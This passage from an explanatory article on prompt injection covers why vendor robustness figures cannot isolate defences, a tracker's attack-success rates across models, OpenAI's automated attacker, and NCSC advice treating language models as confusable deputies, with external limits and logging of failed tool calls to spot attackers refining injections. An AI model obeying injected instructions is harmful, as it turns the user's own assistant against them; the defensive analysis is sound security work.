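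None of these figures isolates the effect of a separator. Anthropic doesn't disclose everything that makes its models resist injections, and even the September coding runs without probes included other classifiers. Comparisons between companies have the same problem, because Gray Swan tests other developers' models through their public services, which may include safeguards that outsiders can't see. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These results may help a company choose a product, but a developer can't use them to work out how much tags or fine-tuning contributed.

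OpenAI has also moved towards adaptive testing. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's latest models had reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses before release. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Official guidance

The NCSC's position is similar. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model, because it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He therefore treats prompt injection as a residual risk that organisations have to manage, and advises them not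 to use a language model where they can't tolerate that risk.

He still recommends making attacks harder, and mentions Microsoft's marking techniques and XML tags. But he puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. His advice comes from a blog post, not a formal standard, although he links it to ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on AI security.

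David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. For the fictional mail assistant, those failures would probably appear in the attacker's account rather than the victim's, so the company would have to look for them across all accounts. The company wouldn't see them if the attacker practised on a private copy of a similar model.
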